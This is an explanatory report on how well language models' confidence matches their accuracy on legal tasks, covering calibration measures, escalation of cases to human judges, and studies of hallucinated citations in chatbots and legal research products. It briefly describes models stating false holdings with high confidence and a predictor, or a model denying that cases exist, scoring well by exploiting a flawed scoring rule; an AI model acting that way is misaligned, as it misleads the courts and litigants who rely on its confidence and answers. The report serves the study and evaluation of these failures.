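# Calibration and expressed confidence of language models on legal reasoning tasks

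## What calibration means and why it matters for sending cases to human judges

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer questions, including legal ones. Whoever runs the model can also get an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match the model's actual record. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 are right.

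Calibration matters to courts and public agencies because of one proposal for clearing their backlogs. An automated system would decide the cases in which its confidence is high and escalate the rest to a human adjudicator, such as a judge or a benefits officer.

Hybrids of software and human judgment already exist outside the courts. Wu (2019), in *Will artificial intelligence eat the law*, described how large online platforms remove forbidden posts: software filters some out before they appear, hired reviewers check what gets flagged, and a small policy group debates the hard cases. Two plans for courts sort cases by size or by tier instead. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, reported an Estonian project in which software would decide claims of €7,000 or less, with an appeal to a human judge. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023)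 describes a proposal to replace lower-tier judges, such as county court judges in England, and keep the higher tiers human so that experienced judges continue to develop precedent. Under both plans, someone has to appeal the software's decision before a human looks at the case. When cases are sorted by confidence, the system chooses which ones a human sees before anyone has lost, so its confidence score matters much more.

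Nobody seems to have handed whole cases to software yet. HULR's *Robot Judges?*, an overview in a student law journal, mentions scholars who would have software sort cases into easy and hard ones and decide the easy ones. But it found no jurisdiction that appeared to have handed over whole cases, and the Estonian system did not seem to have materialised. Scottish Legal News (2026) reported in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* that the judiciary's position statement of October 2026 lets AI support court work in England and Wales but not replace judicial decision-making.

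For the proposal to work, a model's confidence has to match its accuracy, so that people can tell how many wrong decisions a given cut-off lets through. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or the cases sent to judges will need human review no more than the cases the system keeps. And it has to fall when the law is contested, because people most want a judge in those cases. A model can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another, and the usual measures don't always show this.

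### Terms and formulas

In legal work, a hallucination is an output that misstates the law or cites a source that does not support it. Examples include an invented precedent and a real precedent cited for something the court never held. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe hallucination in general as stating incorrect facts with high confidence. The high confidence matters for escalation because a wrong answer at 0.97 becomes a decision without human review, while one at 0.55 probably goes to a person.

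A model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1, read as the chance that the answer is right. An operator can ask the model for this number, compute it from the model's internal probabilities, or measure how often repeated runs give the same answer. The definitions below apply to all three methods.

It is impossible to check one confidence figure against one case. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, a prediction made at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it comes true and by 0.7 if it doesn't, so there is always some error. Evaluators therefore sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

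$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B$ the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average confidence. Zero is the best value. ECE depends somewhat on how the evaluator draws the bins. Lane notes that it also shrinks as the test set grows, even when the model's quality stays the same, so it is risky to compare an ECE from 200 questions with one from 5,000.

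The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that returns 0.5 for everything scores 0.25. Because the Brier score responds both to calibration and to how well the model tells its good answers from its bad ones, a single value doesn't reveal which of the two is at fault.

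Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that strong discrimination neither requires nor implies good calibration.

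Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides itself. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all cases. For example, if 72 of 100 answers are right, the base rate of right answers is 0.72.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a model answers 100 cases. It answers 60 of them at a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those answers are right, which is 80%. It answers the other 40 at 0.70, and 24 are right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so

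$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$$

If the agency sets its cut-off at 0.9, the system decides 60 cases, a coverage of 0.60, and gets 12 of them wrong. An official who trusted the confidence figure of 0.95 would have expected 3 errors. Because the system is overconfident, four times as many people as expected get a wrong decision that no human has reviewed.

Still, the numbers are worth something. The 40 escalated cases contain 16 of the model's 28 mistakes, whereas 40 cases drawn by lot would contain about 11. (Where the cut-off ought to sit depends on what each kind of mistake costs, a separate problem.)

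A second model answers the same 100 cases, gives a confidence of 0.72 every time and is right 72 times. All its answers fall in one bin, where the average confidence equals the share of right answers, so the ECE is zero. But its confidence scores can't be used to choose which cases to escalate, because a cut-off above 0.72 sends all of them to a human judge and a cut-off below 0.72 sends none.

This is a known weakness of the measure. Lane gives the same example with a constant 60%, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the broader point that, on earlier calibration measures, a predictor can lower its measured error by ignoring the details of the case and repeating the base rate. This can easily happen in law. If a tribunal dismisses 72% of appeals, a system that answers "dismissed, 0.72" to every appeal is perfectly calibrated without reading any of the files.

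One might hope that the Brier score would expose the second model. Here it does not:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, at 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.210 | 0.62 |
| Second model, at 0.72 throughout | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| First model, corrected to 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

The constant model scores slightly better than the first one. Lane's breakdown of the score shows why. It takes reliability (the squared calibration gaps), subtracts resolution (how far accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy), and adds uncertainty (the score from always stating the base rate). For the first model that gives 0.0175 − 0.0096 + 0.2016. Its confidence sorts the cases a little, but its overstatement raises the score by more than the sorting lowers it. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, makes this comparison directly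 with the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the base rate's. The first model's skill score is about −0.04, and anything below zero is worse than always stating the base rate.

The bottom row shows why the first model is still more useful. If the agency learns from past cases that answers marked 0.95 are correct 80% of the time and those marked 0.70 are correct 60% of the time, it can relabel them accordingly. The ECE then drops to zero, the Brier score falls below that of the constant model, and the ranking doesn't change. Relabelling can often correct miscalibration without changing the model, at least while new cases resemble the old ones. It can't correct the second model's lack of discrimination, because that model gives every case the same number.

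### Ignorance and unsettled law

Even the corrected model may fail to separate risky cases from safe ones, which is what a court would most want from it. Take the 60 cases now labelled 0.80, of which 48 are right, and suppose that 30 turn on settled law and 30 on points over which judges disagree. The model could be right in 28 of the settled cases and 20 of the contested ones. Accuracy in the bin is still 80% and the ECE is still zero, but the contested cases, a third of them wrong, get the same label as the settled ones. Lane describes a diagram that splits every bin in two to detect this kind of cancellation. It works only if someone has recorded a feature that separates the two halves, such as whether the law was contested.

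A deeper problem than averaging is that a model's confidence can be low for quite different reasons. Suppose a model returns a confidence of 0.6 on each of two unemployment claims. The first depends on whether the claimant filed in time. The statute fixes the number of days, and any clerk could look it up, but the model saw little of that statute in training. In the second, the claimant quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from Colorado, where the adjudicator must ask whether the cut was "unreasonable" given economic conditions, the employer's finances and what similarly placed workers accepted. Suppose that the model has absorbed all the guidance on this question, and that competent adjudicators would still split six to four.

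The model's confidence is the same for the filing question and the pay-cut question, but the two need different handling. A better search would settle the filing question, so sending it to a judge wastes the judge's time. The pay-cut question needs somebody with the authority to choose, because no amount of searching will remove the doubt.

Machine-learning researchers call the two sources of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, for instance when a question lies outside its training. Aleatoric uncertainty is present when the correct responses themselves vary. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) defines both terms for language models but calls the division too crude. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) separates them in principle by noting that aleatoric uncertainty would remain even in an infinitely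 large model trained on infinite data, but it concedes that it is generally difficult to tell which kind is present, or whether both are.

Ignorance can also make a model overconfident. If two lines of authority conflict and the model has seen only one, it may well return 0.95 because nothing it has learned points to a dispute. So the confidence figure alone doesn't establish whether the law is contested or settled.

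*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), which classifies the reasons judges disagree, distinguishes genuine ambiguity in the law from thin or contradictory evidence. Afane and colleagues draw a similar distinction and argue that calibration does not solve the second problem, because it concerns how sure a model should be given the information it has, and whether that information is enough to answer at all has to be settled first. If the file omits whether the claimant objected to the pay cut, somebody has to ask her. Afane and colleagues cite an automated unemployment system in Michigan that could not recognise when a file was insufficient and, in 2015, falsely accused over 20,000 residents of fraud.

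Legal theorists disagree about whether the law always has an answer. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) contrasts a formalist view, on which a correct answer always exists and lawyers merely fail to know it, with a later view on which the doctrine itself can leave the matter open. We probably don't need to settle this dispute to decide which cases to send to a judge. Legal difficulty, meaning the degree to which competent lawyers or judges disagree about the right answer, can be measured on either view and is a reason to involve a judge on both. The same work also notes that a court's ruling eliminates the indeterminacy. A test set built from decided cases therefore lists one answer to a question that may have been open on the day of the hearing.

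Disagreement among adjudicators affects how calibration is measured. If adjudicators split six to four on each of many claims like the pay-cut claim, a model that returns 0.6 for the majority view describes the state of opinion perfectly. But if the answer key records the majority view, the model is right every time with an average confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.40. To bring its ECE down to zero, it would have to return 1.0, expressing complete certainty on questions where four adjudicators in ten disagree with the majority. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and conclude that ECE does not apply to such data. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgments on each case.

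Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, still use the ECE, but they draw each "true" answer at random from the range of expert opinion. If 60% of experts hold the majority view, that view counts as right 60% of the time, and a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides a model's raw scores by one constant, leaves confidence too high on disputed items if engineers tune it to majority answers. The relabelling that corrected the first model above can also do harm on such items, depending on whose answers the agency based it on.

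A court judgment is more like one of these random draws than a majority vote, at least where a single judge hears the case and the parties could just as easily have come before another. The official answers to a bar examination are closer to the majority view. The same 0.6 confidence on the same disputed point can therefore be well calibrated when scored against real judgments but badly underconfident when scored against an examination key.

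## Defining and counting wrong legal answers

Every calibration measure compares a model's confidence in an answer with whether the answer was right, so someone has to mark the answers first. Bar examinations and sets of past judgments already include the correct answers. But a model that drafts a memo or a decision makes dozens of claims and cites authorities for many of them. Evaluators disagree about which failures count as errors and what total to divide them by. This is partly why published error rates for legal work range from about 1% to almost 90%.

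### Kinds of error

An American case citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" gives the parties, the volume and first page of the printed report, the page relied on (the pincite), the court and the year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the mistakes that courts had found in real filings into five kinds:

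- **A case that does not exist.** A plaintiff in Nevada without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case.
- **A wrong name.** The name belongs to one case and the reference to another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- **A wrong page.** The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the quoted or supporting passage.
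- **A misquotation.** The words in quotation marks do not appear in the opinion, even if they capture its sense.
- **A misrepresented holding.** The case is real but does not support the claim. One lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which that opinion never discusses.

Researchers call an answer misgrounded when the opinion it cites doesn't support its claim. A database lookup exposes an invented case or a mismatched name within seconds, but someone has to read and understand the opinion to find a misgrounded answer. Misrepresenting a holding is also more serious than giving a wrong page number, which is usually a nuisance, because it can lead a court to decide a case wrongly.

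Some legal answers are wrong even though the sources they cite are real. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article for the non-profit Free Law Project, gives the examples of relying on a case that a later court overturned and conceding points the client didn't need to give up. Amendments to statutes cause the same problem. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai woman who died without a spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed her old-age lump sum. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. The 2015 text does list them, so a model that applies the current statute to the 2014 case will wrongly conclude that the sister was entitled to the money.

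Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cite a provision that has since changed. They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades a model on which version of the law it applied. A model that applies current law can therefore be marked wrong if the answer key was built from old judgments.

### Whether the authority licenses the claim

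Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop treating invented citations as the core of the problem and ask whether the authority licenses the claim. They call this relation legal warrant. A claim has it when the source exists, supports the proposition, applies in the legal setting at hand, is current on the relevant date, and carries the weight that the system gives it. (A dissent or an agency's FAQ page doesn't bind anyone the way a statute does.)

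In one example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is wrong even though the cited rule is real, relevant and accurately described. This error would only make the user hurry, but if a model answered 60 days when the limit was 30, the user could miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

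To grade an answer for warrant, an annotator picks out the claims that could change what the user does and links each one to the authority offered for it. The annotator then gives each link one of seven labels: direct support, inferential support, partial support, contradiction, no address (the source is on topic but doesn't cover the point), out of scope, or unsettled. The annotator separately grades whether the system should have answered, asked for a missing fact, narrowed its claim or declined.

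The "unsettled" label is the most useful for deciding which cases need a judge. It lets annotators record that authorities conflict, which an ordinary answer key can't do. A model would then earn credit for reporting the conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 prompts would require roughly 125 to 250 hours of expert work, and they expect lawyers to disagree over some labels. Their evidence so far is also thin, consisting of six prompts designed to cause trouble and 18 answers they wrote themselves. The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish a citation that is merely real and relevant from one that supports the claim, but it doesn't measure how often actual models confuse the two. They concede that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed how a system was judged.

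Even careful definitions of support can conflict. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, most of them written by a language model and each labelled supported, refuted or not found. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the section number of the traffic law that covers this offence, so the claim is labelled "not found", and models were often marked wrong for accepting it. Under the warrant scheme it would probably count as inferential support, because the section number identifies the offence. A model that answers "supported" with 0.95 confidence would then be overconfident under the paper's labels but correct under the warrant scheme.

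### Direct questions about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of legal hallucinations in *Large Legal Fictions*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. The rates they found don't describe current models, but later researchers still use the study's design and cite its numbers.

One study drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked language models 14 kinds of question about them, in more than 800,000 queries. The easy questions asked whether a case exists, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Medium-difficulty questions asked, for example, whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below. The hardest asked whether two precedents agree, or what a case's central holding is.

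Pooled over the nine question types whose answers could be checked against records, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When asked whether two precedents agree, the models did about as well as random guessing.

No such records existed for the other five types, which included the central holding. For these, the researchers asked the model each question twice, with some randomness switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong, but answers that agree can both be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake. The resulting error rates, such as 63% for central holdings, are therefore minimums.

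Models had the lowest error rates on Supreme Court cases, higher rates on courts of appeals cases and the highest on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, most models' error rates fell sharply for the most prominent tenth, with prominence measured by Dahl and colleagues from how cases cite one another. Rates were lowest for cases from 1953 to 1969 and higher for the oldest and newest cases.

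The models presumably failed on obscure cases because their training data contained less about those cases, a gap that a search could fill. These failures do not show which legal questions are difficult, since nobody disputes who wrote a given district court opinion. The study does not establish whether models also err more where judges disagree.

Two further tests show how a scoring rule can reward a habit. Dahl and colleagues built false premises into some questions, asking about a dissent by a judge who hadn't dissented, or for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it never overruled. The models often supplied the dissent or the year. Llama 2 rarely did, but in many of the dissent questions it simply denied that the case or the judge existed, and the scoring counted this as a success. The test of whether a case exists had the opposite flaw. It used only real cases,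 so a model could score perfectly by always saying yes, and the models did lean that way. (All four models were also overconfident.)

### Citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to how people use these models. They took filings in which courts had found invented citations, wrote prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default model for free users. They then checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener, the Free Law Project's open database, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

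The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and the cases are less famous. Obscurity can't fully explain the rise, since the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rates. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and there have been several releases since.

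The 58% error rate for GPT-4 and the 1.23% rate for GPT-4o measure different things, so they don't show that models improved almost fiftyfold in under a year. Dahl and colleagues picked cases at random, many of them obscure, and asked the model questions about them. In the drafting test, the model chose which cases to cite and could choose ones it knew. The studies also define errors differently. Dahl and colleagues counted a wrong judge or a wrong outcome as an error, while Liu and colleagues counted only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match. Under the second definition, a brief that cited twenty real cases and misrepresented every one would have an error rate of 0%, which is why Liu and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound.

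A per-citation error rate also understates the share of documents affected. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation 22% of the time at a rate of 1.23%, and 74% of the time at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make the true shares lower, but the share of affected briefs matters more to a court than the per-citation rate because courts receive whole briefs.

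In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models without internet access. Of the 5,140 legal norms the models cited, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but the wrong norm, and 1.6% did not exist. The error rate is therefore 1.6% under the narrow definition, which counts only invented norms, and 46.8% if wrong norms also count. A language model graded the citations, after the researchers had validated it against human experts. Accuracy varied widely between models, and 90.3% of the norms GPT-5.4 cited were correct.

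Measured performance also depends on the question format. Accuracy on the Colombian multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, but no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on written answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, while factual correctness grades the content of a free-text answer, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. The two scores ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94), so a buyer choosing between models could use the cheaper multiple-choice test. Calibration depends on the absolute level of accuracy, so the ranking alone isn't enough to measure it.

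Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, collected 189 essay answers from GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, and had a law graduate check every mention of a precedent or a statute. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 (14.8%) were false. Readers can easily mistake the 66.9% for the share of all hallucinations that involved precedents. That share was only about 44%, because the models mentioned statutes much more often.

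The same study shows that a low citation error rate can be a poor sign of answer quality, because a model can keep its rate down by citing very little. With no sample answers or statutes in the prompt, 34.7% of o3's mentions of legal authorities were false, against 11.7% of GPT-4o's. But o3 mentioned 681 authorities in its 21 answers and GPT-4o only 103, and the law faculty who graded the essays gave o3 an average of 29.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. When the researchers added sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes to the prompt, o3's error rate fell to 22.8%, which suggests that at least part of the problem was missing knowledge.

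More recent results show fewer invented citations. In the test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, published in November 2026 and covering 33 models, the best models almost never invented a citation when answering from memory. Weaker models often did, and most of the inventions were whole laws. These results may not carry over to American case law, which offers more to cite than a national statute book. A model that invents nothing can also still be wrong. The best one, with a search tool, scored 7.78 out of 10 on the Thai bar's grading scale. Hicks describes new research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The best models' errors seem to be shifting from fabrication to mistakes that only a careful reader will find.

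### Automated checkers and the labels they produce

Evaluators with thousands of citations to mark would like a model to do the work, and Liu and colleagues tested whether one can. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had language models to write with, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written case summaries from the study by Dahl and colleagues. Models with access to legal databases and web search were then asked to find the errors in a test portion of the set. The table gives recall, the share of each kind of error that the model found.

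| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 had high recall but raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test set included 132 correct citations that were missing from it, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as hallucinated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds. Missing data also made wrong page numbers in citations harder to detect, because about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

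Models can still miss wrong citations when they have the text of the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave that text to fourteen model configurations. They caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, but when only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it dealt with the right topic. A few of these misses may be errors in the answer key, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

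Models are more likely to miss an unsupported legal claim than a contradicted one. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full opinion along with each claim. The models wrongly accepted 15.4% of the claims that the opinion neither supports nor contradicts, and 4.3% of those it contradicts. The best model reached 97% accuracy overall. The weakness on unsupported claims is awkward for an agency that wants to automate its checking, because hurried human readers are also most likely to miss a plausible claim that the source never makes.

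Dahl and colleagues had graded the 300 summaries of case holdings by the contradiction test, which marked 115 as not hallucinated. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as correct. At least 73 of the 115 were therefore false, and had passed because the model's second answer was consistent with its first. The 300 are not a random sample, so they can't be used to correct the original study's error rate, but they show that the minimum error rate given by the test can be far below the true rate.

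Calibration results can be misleading when an evaluator uses agreement between repeated runs both to measure a model's confidence and to decide which of its answers are right. A model that repeats the same false holding every time then gets high confidence and a mark of "right", so it looks well calibrated whatever the case held.

Human work is also an imperfect standard. When Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, so the researchers had to correct their answer key.

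### Court matters involving hallucinations

The number cited most often in public debate comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 206 cases in July 2025, when MPR News (2025) carried an interview with him. By October 2026 it listed 2,203, including 1,264 from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

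Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. Charlotin told an interviewer that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". The count is best read as a minimum number of incidents.

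A count of court filings found to contain fake cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Suppose that courts received 100,000 such filings in one year and 2% contained a fake case, and that the next year they received a million and 0.5% did. The number of filings with fake cases would rise from 2,000 to 5,000, even though their share fell by three quarters. The count also grows when judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully, even if the error rate stays the same.

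The database probably also overrepresents invented cases, because a simple search can show that a case doesn't exist, but a court has to study an opinion to find that a party misrepresented it. The figures don't show whether lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves, since the number of AI-assisted filings from each group is unknown.

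## Testing legal research products

LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and several younger companies sell legal research products that search a collection of cases and statutes, then have a language model write an answer from the results. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), should prevent many mistakes about obscure cases, because the model can use the text of the opinion instead of relying on what it learned in training. But the search can go wrong, and the model can misread the results.

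### From question to cited answer

A RAG product first uses the question to search its collection. Some search programs rank passages by the words they share with the question. Others convert the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The product adds the top passages to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Commercial products have further steps. In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), a LexisNexis executive described software that identifies the user's intent, ranks the results and checks citations against Shepard's, the company's citation service.

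Errors at different steps can add up. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes how researchers asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The product offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*, presumably because the search had matched the first name. The model then described the case as an appeal from a decision by Judge Ellis, which makes no sense if Wilgarten wrote the opinion. Judge Brinkema actually wrote it. Even a better search could not have found the right document, because none existed, so the only good answer was that no such judge seems to exist.

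In other cases the right document existed, but the search missed it. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. The model can also misread a relevant document. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the decision that had overruled it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

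Outdated law is harder to catch. Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that test in *Dobbs* in 2022. According to LawSites, the model cited a real case that no court had overturned, but drew its answer from that opinion's discussion of an older case that had since been overruled. Checking whether the cited case was still good law would not have caught the error. A passage from another state can mislead a model in the same way, because similarity search finds text on the right subject whether or not it binds the user's court.

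Search may well make a model more confident in a wrong answer if it returns a passage that is fluent and relevant but outdated. Without search, a model that lacks information about a question has at least some reason to report low confidence.

### The 2024 product tests

Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these products in 2024 and published it the following year as *Hallucination-Free?* They wrote over 200 legal questions and preregistered them, meaning that they put the set on record before the test and couldn't adjust it to fit the results. As Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's own summary, explains, the questions were of four kinds:

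- general research, such as doctrine, holdings and bar examination questions;
- law that differs between courts or has recently changed;
- questions built on a false premise;
- simple facts that need no interpretation.

Human graders classified every answer as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. Accurate answers were both correct and grounded, meaning that their sources supported them. Hallucinated answers were false or misgrounded. Incomplete answers were refusals, or answers that lacked authorities or other key information without necessarily being wrong. A second grader chose the same category 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77.

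| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 18% | 17% | 62% | about 45% |

The last column is not in the researchers' published figures. It shows hallucinated answers as a share of all answers not classed as incomplete. The incomplete shares for the first two products were calculated by subtracting their other shares from 100%. The bottom row adds up to 97%, and Stanford HAI gives that product's hallucination rate as "more than 17%", so the last figure in the row is approximate. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

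Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but it left most questions without a full answer. Nearly half of the answers it did complete were hallucinated. An agency that escalated every case this product didn't fully answer would send most of its caseload to human adjudicators and still couldn't trust the product's answers in the remaining cases.

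Answer length explains some of the difference in hallucination rates between Westlaw (33%) and Lexis+ AI (17%). LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and a longer answer has more places to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words each time and made errors at the same rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination. Length would then account for a little over half of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because errors don't fall evenly across a text.

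With about 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way for the 17% figure and 6 to 7 for the 33% figure, so the difference between the two products is probably real. It is less clear how far either figure applies to everyday research, because the researchers designed the questions to be challenging and nobody knows how often real users ask similar ones.

### The vendors' objections

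The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, a general research product, with Ask Practical Law AI, which answers only from a library of practice guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for case-law research. The study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to it.

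The choice of product affected one of the study's best-known examples. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, and attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. When Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it correctly answered that she hadn't dissented.

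Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they added it to the study within about a week. The company had been right that the comparison was unfair. The Westlaw tool answered far more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI had, but it also hallucinated almost twice as often.

In its reply to the revision, Thomson Reuters reported that the tool answered correctly about 90% of the time in internal tests. The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers' set included types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. That could be true, and both figures could be correct for the questions used in each test, but outsiders can't check the 90% figure. LLRX quotes the blog Legal AI World, which complained that the vendors disputed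 the study's method and pointed to data they had not made public.

If the product had attached a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, based on its 90% accuracy in internal tests, its expected calibration error on the researchers' questions would have been 0.48, because it answered 42% of them correctly. A court that uses confidence scores to decide which cases to escalate cares most about unusual questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones.

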